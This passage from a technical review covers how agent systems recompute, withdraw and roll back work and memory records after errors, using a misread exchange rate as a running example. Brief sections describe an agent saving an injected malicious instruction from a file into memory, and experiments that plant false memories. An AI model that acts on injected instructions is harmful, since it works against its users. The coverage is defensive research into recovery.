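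Qi and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-14B in two existing applications. One uses LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, and the other uses LLMCompiler, which plans tool calls so they can run in parallel. The suffix method had the same records as REVISE, so the difference in results comes from REVISE redoing fewer steps. The LLMCompiler rows cover the cases with complete records.

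| Measure | Full restart | Suffix | REVISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph: model calls | 10.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| LangGraph: total model time | 1,521 ms | 1,138 ms | 567 ms |
| LangGraph: median time to finish | 719 ms | 711 ms | 669 ms |
| LLMCompiler: model calls | 6.00 | 5.19 | 3.56 |
| LLMCompiler: total tokens | 2,537 | 2,482 | 2,337 |

REVISE made 56% fewer model calls than a full restart in LangGraph and 41% fewer in LLMCompiler. Users' waiting time fell by only 6% compared with the suffix method, probably because the steps that REVISE skipped could run alongside others. The jobs were also very small, averaging eight tokens of output per model call in LangGraph. In replays of code reviews on real repositories, REVISE redid 13% less work than the suffix method, with no measurable change in the time to finish.

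The savings matter more on busy servers. Within a 25-second limit, REVISE completed no more workflows than the suffix method when load was at the servers' measured capacity, but it completed about 3% more at 10% above capacity and about 5% more at 30% above.

All 15,939 test runs gave the same result as a full restart with the latest data, and none published an outdated result or effect. Most (15,000) came from the server test, but 300 used deliberately awkward timing, such as a step that reads a field just after it has changed. In these tests, REVISE redid everything it needed to, but its results could still be wrong because a full restart can also produce a wrong answer.

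In a separate test with 12,000 workflows, REVISE redid 50% of the work with complete records, 82% when the experimenters hid half of the records, and 100% with none. Hiding half of the records therefore eliminated almost two-thirds of the savings.

Selective retraction may also help in only a minority of real cases. Qi and colleagues examined 30 messages that users sent while a coding agent was working, and judged 20 of them to be real revisions. Only six seemed to leave a separate branch of work untouched. In ten, redoing everything after the change was mostly the right approach, and three affected a single chain of steps or the whole job. The team chose the sample to find different types of revision, so these numbers don't show how common each type is.

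An ordinary agent is harder to repair in this way because all of its steps share one context, so a record of which fields a step opened doesn't show what the model picked up from earlier text. REVISE also depends on identifying which field has changed. In the accounts, the rate document was correct from the start, so comparing its old and new versions would not reveal the error. The agent would have to save its reading in a separate field, such as "1.25, euros per dollar", which the reviewer could change.

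### When to reuse earlier work

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose a strict rule for reusing old results, which they call execution lineage. Each step has an identifier:

k(v) = h(σ(v), x(v), {k(u)})

Here σ(v) is the step's definition, x(v) its inputs, {k(u)} the identifiers of the steps it directly depends on, and h a function that turns these into a short code. The system reuses a step's stored result if its identifier is unchanged, and otherwise runs the step again. The tax provision's identifier is computed from the revenue's, which is computed from the rate reading's, so a change to the reading's identifier also changes the other two. The supplier checks keep their identifiers, so the system reuses their results.

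The formula doesn't include the step's own output, so an error in that output doesn't change the step's identifier. The accounts agent misread a correct document while following unchanged instructions, so the system would restore the stored misreading even after the reviewer finds the error. To prevent this, the reviewer has to edit the stored result or change the step's instructions, for example by asking which currency the rate is per.

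Rosen and Rosen tested their system with GPT-5.2 on a policy memo about expanding telehealth, running each condition three times. They compared it with an ordinary agent that received the old memo and the current sources, and with one that was also told what had changed.

In the first test, the change concerned staff recruitment and was irrelevant to the memo, so the right response was to leave the memo alone. The graph system did so every time, using 382 input tokens, while both ordinary agents rewrote the memo every time, using about 11,700. The agent that wasn't given details of the change added irrelevant recruitment material in two of three runs, and the agent that was given them did so in all three. Telling an agent what has changed evidently doesn't ensure that it leaves unaffected work alone.

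In the second test, someone edited the criteria behind the memo's recommendation. All three systems included the new criteria in the final memo. The graph system also kept its intermediate documents consistent with the memo, while the ordinary agents scored 0.5 out of 1 for consistency. The graph system took 74 seconds, and the other two took 39 and 31 seconds.

Three runs are very few, and the comparison favours the graph system, which was given the dependency graph and a plan for what to redo. Its perfect score in the first test therefore mainly shows that the plan worked. The experiment didn't test the harder task of building a correct graph from an ordinary agent's history.

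*CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to selecting patients for medical studies. A step's result is reusable only if the step is unchanged, its stored data are still available and every step it depends on is also reusable. In one example, a user changed a potassium threshold from 5.5 to 6.0, and the system redid the potassium search and whatever used its results. In another, the user widened the permitted gap between a high potassium reading and a procedure from 7 to 14 days. The system kept the results of both searches and redid only the comparison of dates and the steps after it.

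Chen and colleagues also tested how well a model turns a user's correction into a change to the stored criteria. Across 126 corrections, changing only the affected criteria was about as accurate for individual criteria as rewriting them all. It cut the average wait from 49 to 17 seconds for corrections made after the criteria were complete. It used 38% fewer model calls but 16% more tokens, because each call needed a longer prompt.

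Selective repair may be worse than a full rewrite at fitting the parts together. It combined criteria correctly with "and" and "or" in 86% of cases, compared with 94% for a full rewrite, although with only 35 cases the difference could be chance. It asked the user to clarify an ambiguous correction in one of eight cases, compared with four of eight for the full rewrite. After a selective repair of the accounts, it would therefore be sensible to check that the ledger, the tax provision and the tax return all use the same revenue figure.

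## Withdrawing dependent records from long-term memory

After the reviewer restores the ledger in the accounts example, the agent's long-term memory still holds the instruction "Multiply dollar invoices by 1.25" from step 44. Suppose the agent also saved its reading of the rate, and later sessions drew two conclusions from the inflated revenue of €1,250,000:

| Saved record | Follows from | Correct? |
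|---|---|---|
| "The rate is 1.25 euros per dollar" | The misreading at step 12 | No |
| "Multiply dollar invoices by 1.25" | The rate | No |
| "The company is too large for the small-firm tax relief" (limit €1,000,000) | Revenue | No, because revenue is €800,000 |
| "The company needs an audit" (threshold €700,000) | Revenue | Yes |

If the reviewer deletes the first record, the other three stay. The third mentions neither a currency nor a rate, so a search for the error will probably miss it, but it will still come up when someone searches for tax reliefs next spring.

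### Copies and conclusions outlive the original

A language model writes most of what a typical memory store holds. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes one run in which the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. The model reads earlier memories while writing new ones, so new memories build on earlier ones, but the store doesn't record when one paraphrases another.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) tested deletion in a memory store that also holds summaries of its records. Deleting only the original record left its content about as recoverable from the summary as if nothing had been deleted. Rewriting the summary from cleaned input, removing it, or replacing the content with a redaction marker all worked.

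Searching for similar records is an unreliable way to find what else to delete. After *MemCut* (2026) deleted private facts about users and the records derived from them, 85–99% of the facts could still be inferred from other conversations. A cleanup that searched for related records by similarity left 48–86% recoverable, although ten well-chosen deletions per fact would have removed all the evidence that annotators had marked. A false fact usually has less independent evidence behind it than a true one, so errors should be easier to remove, but a similarity search can still miss some of that evidence.

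### How stored errors get into later tasks

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that save each finished task and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for new tasks. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one classified attacks on a network. All three used GPT-4o-mini.

When a new task closely resembled a saved one, the agent's output closely resembled the saved output. The researchers call this experience-following. It helps when the saved output is right. When it is wrong, the agent tends to copy the mistake and save the result, which gives later tasks another bad example. The table shows success rates in percent:

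| What the agent saves | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

All three agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing new, though only slightly worse on network attacks. To isolate the effect of the errors, Xiong and colleagues replaced the saved driving outputs with correct ones and retrieved the same examples. The agent that saved everything did worse than this error-free version from the start, and the gap grew as it saved more.

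The same researchers also tested deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results, which doesn't require anyone to know what is wrong with a record. When results were judged against the known answers, this raised success on all three tasks, for example from 63.3% to 67.7% on the network attack task. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered success on that task from 60.7% to 53.1%. The method probably wouldn't remove the accounts agent's rule, because a judge without the correct revenue would see a well-formed ledger entry and count it as a success.

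A rule can return after the reviewer deletes it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe "error reproduction," in which a faulty rule shapes a run, the agent saves the log of that run, and a model later infers the same rule from the log. If the reviewer deletes the instruction to multiply, the log of step 15 still shows a conversion by multiplication, from which a model could infer the instruction again.

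Their remedy is to keep the logs and outcomes but write any guidance afresh for each task and discard it afterwards. This outperformed storing rules in memory in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. However, the method also chose among several ways of using the logs, so the gain doesn't measure how much harm reproduced errors cause. On error reproduction, the researchers report only that later rules were associated with earlier ones.

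### The locality argument

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, argue that a memory that stores facts separately can't solve this problem, no matter how good the model reading it is. Their agent publishes software and other items only if they pass a check. Checks take a lot of resources, so the agent remembers the results.

In one of their examples, a software library relies on a model, and the model relies on a signing key. All three pass in session 1. In session 23, the user mentions an advisory that revokes the key, and in session 29 the user asks the agent to publish the library. The record that the library passed was true when the agent saved it, but the library would no longer pass. The argument runs as follows:

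1. A conclusion holds only while everything it rests on holds. The library passes only if it is sound itself and the model and the key still pass.
2. News of a failure names only the thing that failed. The advisory mentions the key and not the library.
3. The agent reads only the few records that a search returns, exactly as the store holds them.
4. Take two stores that are identical except that one records the revocation. If a search for the library returns the same records from both, and none is about the key, the model reads the same text in both cases. It therefore makes the same decision, or at least has the same chance of making each decision.
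5. No decision is right in both cases. Publishing is wrong if the key has failed, and holding the library back is wrong if it hasn't. The agent can avoid both mistakes only by checking again, which is the work that memory was supposed to save.

A designer can change only the third premise. Something with access to the whole store has to alter what the agent reads, either by changing the old verdict or by adding the records that verdict depends on.

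In the main experiment, an agent with a plain fact memory wrongly published 844 items that relied on something that had failed. In 645 of these cases, about three-quarters, the agent had read nothing about the failure, so the condition in step 4 held and the argument applies. In the other 199, the agent had a record about the failed item in view and published anyway.

The same researchers point out that an agent can easily record the links when it reaches a conclusion, because the information supporting that conclusion is usually in its context. When something fails weeks later, the conclusion is no longer in context.

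### How Tether withdraws a conclusion

Tether is in effect a truth maintenance system in which a language model creates the links by reading conversations. After each session, the model reads the transcript and about ten related records from the store. It saves new facts and verdicts, and for each verdict it lists the exact versions of the items the verdict depends on. The model may record a pass only if the checking tool returned one.

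Before the agent handles a request, a program goes through all the links in the store. It treats an item as bad if the item's latest verdict is "failed" or "unsettled", or if anything in the store refers to a newer version of the item. It then finds every passing verdict that depends on a bad item, directly or through other items, and shows that verdict to the agent as unsettled. The agent doesn't see the links, only that it has to check the item again. This process takes about 0.07 milliseconds and doesn't call a model.

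Tether recalculates withdrawals at each read and leaves the stored verdict unchanged, so a verdict counts as a pass again once everything it depends on passes. Saving the withdrawals in the store instead raised wrong publications downstream of a failure from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model that updated the memory was then reading values that no session had stated, and it more often left failed items marked as passing.

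### Results on FALLOUT

The team built a benchmark, FALLOUT, that generates long simulated conversations about software, research data and manufactured parts. A language model writes the user's messages without being given the purpose of the test. Each failure comes at least five sessions after the conclusions it undermines. An agent without memory takes part in each conversation once, and every memory system then works from the same transcripts.

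The main test had 60 simulated worlds and 2,903 decisions, all made by gpt-6-luna with reasoning switched off. The agent's instructions were to reuse what was already settled in memory and check the rest. The middle column covers items that should have failed because of something they relied on.

| Memory | Wrongly published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None, check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
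| Plain facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Clear every verdict after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

The plain fact memory has the same search as Tether and almost the same instructions but no links, so the links explain nearly all of the difference between the two. The plain fact memory's error rate rose with distance, from 55% for items directly above a failure to 71% for those three or more links away. The overall rate fell only to 25% when both the agent and the model that wrote the memory had access to the whole store.

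Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are existing memory systems. A-Mem and Graphiti look fairly safe in the table because the agent rechecked most items anyway. In a separate test where the agent had to rely on memory, it wrongly published 37% of such items with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti.

Clearing every verdict after any failure needs no links and was as safe as Tether, but it took 32% more checks. FALLOUT probably makes clearing look better than it would be in practice, because its failures occur late and close together. If failures kept occurring, the agent would soon be checking everything.

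Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still valid, always because a newer version of something had appeared. The agent has to repeat these checks whenever it needs the item, because a fresh pass leaves the newer version in the store.

### What happens when links are missing

In the main test, users stated what an item relied on in the same message that asked for the check. In a variant, some users gave this information in a session of its own, before or after the check:

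| When the user stated the relations | Links recorded | Wrongly published with Tether | With plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the check | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| One checking session before | 84.0% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| Two checking sessions after | 65.8% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

Missing links account for almost all of the increase. The agent wrongly published 1 of 370 items when Tether had the complete chain and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent with incomplete links check everything if even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

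The failure itself can also go unrecorded. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, often missed failures that a user mentioned in passing. As a result, Tether with this model wrongly published 24% of the items that had themselves failed, compared with 9% for plain facts. It did better than plain facts on the affected items, but still wrongly published 30% of them, compared with 78%.

The same problem appeared in a test with 24 real security advisories for the Go programming language. When users forwarded an advisory and asked for the affected versions to be rechecked, the agent wrongly published none of the items that relied on those versions with Tether, compared with 62% with plain facts. When users mentioned the advisory only casually, both memories usually left the affected versions marked as passing, and the agent published about two-thirds of the items that relied on them.

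### Records that were false from the start

The accounts agent's rate was never true, unlike the records in FALLOUT, which were all true when the model wrote them. The locality argument still applies, because it depends only on what the agent reads, not on when the record became false. Links and withdrawal also work the same way. If the memory linked the tax-relief record to the revenue and the revenue to the reading at step 12, marking that reading as false would withdraw the tax-relief record too.

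Other parts of the method carry over less well:

- **Discovery.** A revoked key produces an advisory. Nobody announces a misreading, and no new version of the rate document appears, so the reviewer has to find the error and record it.
- **What the links point to.** A link from the revenue to the rate document would not help, because the document is correct. The link has to lead to the agent's reading of it.
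- **The fresh check.** FALLOUT's checking tool always gives the right answer, but the accounts agent could misread the rate document again.
- **Earlier actions.** Publishing the library before the revocation was fine. With a false rate, everything the agent ever based on it is suspect, including figures it has already sent to someone.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case in which an agent had to name a button on a web page, and the experimenters had planted the wrong label in its memory of the page. The same label also appeared in a fact derived from that memory and in a short saved answer. Deleting all three records stopped the agent from giving the wrong answer but didn't lead it to the right one. It answered correctly only when the system also went back over the earlier steps and wrote corrected versions of the three records.

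### Rebuilding what the withdrawal removed

In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar tested a recovery system on an agent that had read a file containing a malicious instruction. The agent saved the instruction as a working note, along with a correct fact about travel expenses. Once an operator identifies the bad file, the system withdraws every saved item derived from it. It then reruns only the steps that wrote to memory, without the bad input. If it can't clean the inputs to those steps, it rolls everything back to a checkpoint and repeats all the later work.

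Uyar compared recovery methods on eight chains of four sessions each, using fixed rules in place of a language model. The table shows the results for agent memory stored as separate entries.

| Method | Attack still works | Valid facts kept | Model calls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Yes | 0% | 8 |
| Withdraw only | No | 0% | 8 |
| Roll back and redo | No | 75% | 17 |
| Withdraw and rerun memory writes | No | 75% | 9 |

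Methods that redid nothing also used 8 calls, presumably for the sessions that followed, so the repair itself seems to have taken one call instead of nine. When the memory was a running summary, the system had to roll back every time and saved nothing. In a small test with a real model, Qwen2.5-14B, the attack continued in all six runs without recovery and stopped in all six runs with it. Both tests assumed that the operator knew the root and that the links were complete.

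Rerunning the accounts agent's memory write at step 44 with the correct reading might produce the rule "Divide dollar invoices by the current rate in dollars per euro". That is more useful than only deleting the old rule.

The order of the repair matters if other sessions are using the memory. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws all affected records first and returns each one only after its replacement has passed validation. When the links between records were complete, this reduced the share of invalid records that agents could still see from 70–94% to zero. But a record is never repaired if nobody recorded what it was derived from, a limitation that *MemTX* (2026) acknowledges in its own method.

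Some dependent records, such as the audit conclusion, are still correct and don't need rebuilding. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) separates the descendants of an error that are wrong from those that are still correct. In its tests, this cut the number of conclusions the agent had to work out again by 44–57%, with accuracy close to that of a perfect repair.

### Revoking a record when results contradict it

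A memory system can sometimes withdraw a record without links or a reviewer. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, store each record as a key and a value, such as a type of task and the tool that works for it. New evidence with the same key and a different value counts against the record. With s observations for it and f against it, its score is

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

TEPA revokes a record if its score q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A record with ten observations in its favour would need 25 against it before this rule revoked it, so a second rule revokes a record much sooner if about two-thirds of its recent uses have failed. TEPA moves revoked records to an archive that normal searches don't reach.

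After the correct tool suddenly changed in a simulation, TEPA succeeded 95% of the time. An agent without memory succeeded 31% of the time, and one that kept every record active succeeded 21% of the time, so outdated memory was worse than none. Fixed programs made the decisions, so the test shows that the revocation rule works but not how a language model would use the records.

TEPA did much worse on questions that require combining several facts, answering only 4% correctly. It also wouldn't catch the accounts error, because the ledger accepted the wrong revenue and no result counted against the rule. Even if TEPA revoked the rate, the tax-relief record would stay active because it has a different key.

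### Memories that lose their source

Withdrawing a record depends on knowing where it came from, and memory systems often lose that information when they turn a conversation into saved memories. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Memory Becomes Authority* with 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user makes a claim, while in the other, the same claim comes only from another source, such as a document or the assistant, and the user never confirms it. Both conversations can produce the same memory, such as "The user lives in Seattle".

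In a test of seven ways of writing memories, each combined with seven models, 48 of the 49 combinations turned some unconfirmed claims into memories that looked like established facts or instructions. The remaining combination avoided this only by saving none of the claims. On average, the combinations left out 74% of the unconfirmed claims, saved 18% without the necessary limits, and 8% with them.

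When memories didn't name a source, agents that read them acted on 50.3% of the unconfirmed claims and 49.4% of the confirmed ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Naming the source in the memory's text lowered the rate for unconfirmed claims only to 40.5%, while a separate label stating what the claim could be used for lowered it to 5.8%. In a test of the whole process, labels that a model assigned automatically cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, with almost no change in success on legitimate tasks.

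This experiment was about permission, not truth, since an unconfirmed claim can be correct. But a reviewer needs the same kind of label to find everything that rests on the agent's own reading of a document. The instruction to multiply by 1.25 could have a field that reads "inferred by the agent at step 44, not confirmed by the user".

### Delete, mark, lower the rank or check again

Once the reviewer knows which records are suspect, there are several things to do with them:

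| Treatment | What later sessions read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | Copies may survive, and nobody can undo a mistaken deletion |
| Mark as superseded or wrong | Nothing, unless they ask for old records | Works only if every search checks the mark |
| Lower its rank | The record, but less often | The record returns when it matches a query well |
| Require a fresh check | The record, shown as unsettled | Costs time, and the check may repeat the error |

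Lowering a record's retrieval rank is the weakest choice for a known error. Many systems let rarely used memories fade this way, but *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that the right query can still retrieve them. The instruction to multiply dollar invoices by 1.25 would closely match queries made while processing dollar invoices, the one task where it does damage.

Marking suits the root error and anything else that is certainly wrong, but dependents that may still be true, such as the audit conclusion, are better checked again. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang et al., 2026) applies such checks when an agent returns to a project that its colleagues have since changed. In one benchmark, the agent kept 93–98% of the valid information and rejected 98–99% of the invalid. The method brought no consistent gain where updates were explicit about what they replaced, and on another benchmark it used about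 2.3 times as many tokens as simpler methods.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, combine marking and checking in one system. Several of them also worked on Tether. PACMI gives every record one of four states:

- **Active** records can support current decisions.
- **Needs verification** applies to a claim that a changed record supported.
- **Historical only** applies to decisions based on such a claim.
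- **Superseded** records contain a value that newer evidence has replaced.

Suppose an agent remembers that a hotel has rooms available, concludes that it is a good choice and decides to book it. When the agent learns that the hotel is full, it marks the first record as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification and the decision as historical only. Retrieval then favours active records for questions about current plans and the old ones for questions about the past.

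On 300 test questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly and the best alternative 90%. The whole difference came from the 100 questions worded as if an outdated fact were still true. PACMI checks each question for such assumptions in a separate step, and without that step it got 50 of the 100 wrong instead of 3.

Passing changes along the links made less difference. Errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300 without this step, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The researchers acknowledge that the test provides little evidence on this point, because each case had only six old memories and the model could read five records at a time, so it usually saw the new evidence and the affected records even without the links. They also supplied the links by hand, with the same three-record chain in every case, and say that the most important missing experiment is one with imperfect links. The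 work on Tether partly fills this gap. Removing 5%, 10% and 20% of its links led to wrong publication of 6%, 11% and 21% of the affected items.

### When a withdrawn record should stay readable

A superseded record is still the right answer to a question about the past. In the PACMI experiment, a method that had a language model rewrite old memories in place answered only 42% of the historical questions correctly, while the methods that preserved the old text answered at least 95% correctly.

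A record that was always false needs different treatment from one that has gone out of date. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) labels the two separately. With these labels, the question "What was the exchange rate in March?" would not return the accounts agent's misreading, but "What rate did the agent use for the March accounts?" would.

Keeping the old value also protects against mistaken corrections. In one of their examples, a client's budget rises from $30,000 to $50,000, and a week later the user says the increase was an error. Their system follows a link from the new value to the old one and restores $30,000. In their tests, it recovered from all such mistakes, while a memory that overwrites old values recovered from none.

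The arguments for keeping a readable history don't apply to private data that a user wants erased, because the history would still contain the data. *Forget the Lineage* found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into its history table. For malicious instructions, a reasonable compromise is to keep them in an audit store that people can read but the agent can't search.

The errors in the accounts are neither private nor malicious, so the reviewer can keep them, clearly labeled. For most purposes, the agent needs only a short entry: "The March accounts first used a misread exchange rate. The reviewer withdrew the records based on it."

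## Rebuilding state from versions and event logs

Withdrawing individual records from a store works only if the reviewer can identify every record that needs to be withdrawn. If the harness preserves earlier states, the reviewer can instead return to one of them. A **snapshot** is a complete copy of the state at one moment, and an **event log** is an append-only record of every change. A **version** is an earlier state that the system can identify and return to, either from a snapshot or by rebuilding it. **Replay** means rebuilding a state by applying the logged events again in order.

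If S₀ is the starting state and eₙ the event at step n, then

Sₙ = apply(eₙ, Sₙ₋₁),

so the state at step n is the result of applying events 1 to n to the starting state. Snapshots save work. With a copy of S₁₀, the harness needs only event 11 to reach S₁₁.

### The accounts as an event log

Part of the accounts agent's log might look like this, with the reviewer's correction added at the end:

| Event | Recorded change |
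|---|---|
| 12 | Rate: 1.25 euros per dollar |
| 15 | Revenue: €1,250,000 |
| 20 | Tax provision: €250,000 |
| 31 | Supplier checks: 40 of 40 correct |
| 44 | Memory: "Multiply dollar invoices by 1.25" |
| 61 | Reviewer withdraws events 12, 15, 20 and 44 because the agent misread the rate |

To return to step 11, the harness applies only events 1 to 11 to S₀ and leaves the later events in the log. To open a corrected branch, it starts a second log with the same 11 events and adds new ones, such as a rate of 1.25 dollars per euro and revenue of €800,000. The reviewer can then compare the two branches.

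Alternatively, the harness can keep a single log and add the retraction as a new event, like event 61 in the table. Bookkeepers similarly post a reversing entry instead of erasing a wrong one. Applying events 1 to 30 still shows what the agent believed at step 30, including revenue of €1,250,000, while applying all 61 shows what it should believe now. If the reviewer turns out to be wrong, event 62 can withdraw event 61.

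Event 61 has to list the misreading and the events that depended on it. If it withdrew only event 12, replay would still set revenue to €1,250,000, because event 15 stores only the figure, not the calculation behind it. Restoring state from an event log therefore still requires tracing what depended on the error.

### Reconstructing the past and recomputing it

Replaying a ledger's entries always gives the same balance, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently, so rerunning the agent's first 11 steps might not reproduce S₁₁. Faithful replay therefore reuses the recorded model replies and tool results.

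*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that computes an agent's current state from a log of its goal, its rules, every model and tool call, and everything the agent produces. ActiveGraph stores each model reply under a hash (a short code computed from the entire request) and each tool result under the tool's name and arguments. If a request during replay has the same hash as a recorded one, the system returns the recorded reply without calling the model.

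In a demonstration task, researching three companies, the log had 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two runs produced identical logs. The demonstration used prerecorded replies from the start, so it shows that replay can be exact, but not that agents make fewer errors or recover from them better, which Nakajima doesn't claim.

Exact replay also reproduces mistakes. ActiveGraph has a strict mode that repeats a run and stops at the first event that differs from the log. The accounts run could pass this test even though it used the wrong rate.

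Recorded outputs cause a different problem at each stage of a corrected run. At step 12 the request is unchanged, as with execution lineage, so a harness that looks up the recorded reply instead of making a fresh call gets the misreading again. A branch in ActiveGraph makes live calls from its starting point, so the reviewer would need to start it before the model's reply at step 12.

The harness may discard too much at the supplier checks. An ordinary agent sends its whole history with each request, so correcting the rate changes the hash of every later request, and none of the recorded model replies to those requests match. The recorded tool results still match because the supplier lookups use the same arguments. If each step had a smaller prompt that left out the rate, as is possible in ActiveGraph, the model replies would match too.

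A matching tool result can also be out of date. A request to read the revenue account has the same name and arguments before and after the reviewer restores the ledger. The recorded result is €1,250,000, but the restored account is empty.

For the accounts agent, the recorded material sorts as follows:

| Recorded item | Use in the corrected branch |
|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 11 | Keep |
| Text of the rate document | Keep, because it was correct |
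| The agent's reading of the rate | Replace |
| Revenue and tax provision | Recompute |
| Results of the supplier checks | Keep if the bank details haven't changed since |
| Readings of the ledger after step 15 | Read the ledger again |
| Summary from step 35 | Rebuild from the corrected items |
| Saved rule from step 44 | Replace |
| Letter to the bank, if the agent sent one | Keep as a record of something that happened |

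Because of the last row, a corrected branch can't simply replace the old one.

The reviewer needs reconstruction to find the error, because it shows what the agent read and did. Recomputation shows what the agent does now with better information, but it can't establish what the agent would have done at the time, since the model's output might have varied anyway. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as "a new experiment". The recorder has separate modes for inspecting a run, repeating it with recorded results, and repeating it with a changed result. The last mode is experimental, and a changed tool result doesn't yet reach the program that the recorder reruns.

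Recorded results also don't cover new requests from the corrected agent. If it now asks which currency the rate is per, the log has no answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore recommends an explicit rule for requests that match nothing in the recording. A harness could make a live call or stop and ask the reviewer, but it shouldn't return the closest recorded answer.

AgentRewind, the system by Zhuang and colleagues, combines both operations, using its log up to the checkpoint and live calls after it.

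### ChronoMem

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies snapshots and an event log to long-term memory. It is built on Google's Agent Development Kit, whose own rewind command covers only a single session.

Each time the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem adds the event to a log and saves a snapshot of the whole memory, much as Git saves a commit. If version vⱼ comes after event tⱼ, its snapshot is

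S(vⱼ) = snap(e₁, …, e_tⱼ).

ChronoMem marks the active version with a pointer called HEAD, and every memory read uses that version. To roll back, it loads an earlier snapshot, moves HEAD to it and deletes the later versions.

Users don't need to know a version number. They can write something like "go back to before you learned the conversion rule". ChronoMem keeps a short description of what changed in each version and searches these descriptions in two ways, by wording and by meaning. It combines the two rankings with the formula

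score = 1/(k₀ + rank by wording) + 1/(k₀ + rank by meaning),

where k₀ is usually 60. A version that comes third in both searches scores 2/63 ≈ 0.0317 and beats one that comes first by wording and tenth by meaning, which scores 1/61 + 1/70 ≈ 0.0307. A second model then reorders the best candidates, and ChronoMem restores the top one.

Su and colleagues tested whether an agent could behave as if later information had never arrived. They loaded a complete series of conversations into memory, then asked for a rollback in plain language, without giving version numbers, dates or session numbers. After that, they asked questions about the earlier state or requested a summary of it. The conversations came from two existing benchmarks, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench.

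The first table shows how often each search method found the right version. Each cell gives three percentages: how often the method chose exactly the right version, how often the right version was among its top five candidates, and how often its choice was within two versions of the right one.

| Search method | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 9.3 / 22.3 / 13.1 | 14.1 / 44.6 / 23.3 |
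| Meaning only | 8.7 / 23.6 / 12.8 | 12.7 / 46.4 / 24.9 |
| Both | 12.0 / 28.1 / 17.9 | 24.3 / 53.8 / 40.5 |
| ChronoMem (both, then reordered) | 20.5 / 38.9 / 31.2 | 33.4 / 60.2 / 58.0 |

The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for ChronoMem on MemoryAgentBench, 39.4% and 65.2% instead of 33.4% and 60.2%. By either set of figures, ChronoMem usually restored the wrong version. One likely reason is that a request to return to the version before a rule was added also resembles the description of the version that added it.

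The second table shows how well three small models answered questions after the rollback. Each cell lists the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, in that order. LoCoMo scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and MemoryAgentBench scores measure accuracy, both in percent.

| Method | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore later information | 2.3 / 2.8 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 1.2 / 0.0 |
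| The same, with the full history in the prompt | 19.3 / 20.6 / 13.5 | 21.3 / 24.7 / 14.9 |
| Search the history for relevant passages | 28.9 / 27.1 / 19.4 | 35.5 / 34.2 / 31.0 |
| ChronoMem | 36.1 / 38.5 / 31.3 | 53.8 / 55.1 / 44.6 |

ChronoMem also did best on summaries, but all the scores were low. On MemoryAgentBench it scored 7–14%, while the best alternative scored 1–8%. On LoCoMo its summaries overlapped with the reference summaries by 0.17–0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14–0.21 for searching the history.

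These results support restoring the memory instead of telling a model to disregard part of it, at least for small models. Newer and larger models may follow such an instruction much better. The answers improved surprisingly much given that ChronoMem restored the exact version in only a fifth to a third of cases, probably because neighbouring versions give the same answer to many questions. Su and colleagues don't report results with the correct version supplied, which would show how much choosing the wrong version worsened the answers.

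They also planned to count answers that contained later information but do not report the count. Their scores measure whether answers were correct, and a wrong answer could come from later information or from a missing fact, so the evidence that the agents behaved as if nothing had happened later is indirect.

The larger concern in real use is that a rollback deletes the later versions. If ChronoMem picks too early a version, good memories disappear from the version history, and if it picks one too late, the error stays. A harness should at least show the reviewer the version ChronoMem chose before restoring it. ChronoMem also accepts an exact version number, which is the better option once the reviewer has found the right version.

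The rollback covers only long-term memory. If the reviewer used the rollback to remove the accounts agent's saved rule but left the summary in the agent's context, the agent could save the same rule again.

### Whole-memory snapshots or revisions of single records

Google's Memory Bank, formerly part of Vertex AI Agent Engine, keeps a separate history for each memory, saving an unchangeable revision whenever the memory is created or modified, according to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*. A developer can roll back a single memory by giving a revision's identifier. Developers can also label revisions with their data source and search by that label. If the accounts agent had labelled everything it took from its reading at step 12, the reviewer could find those revisions more easily.

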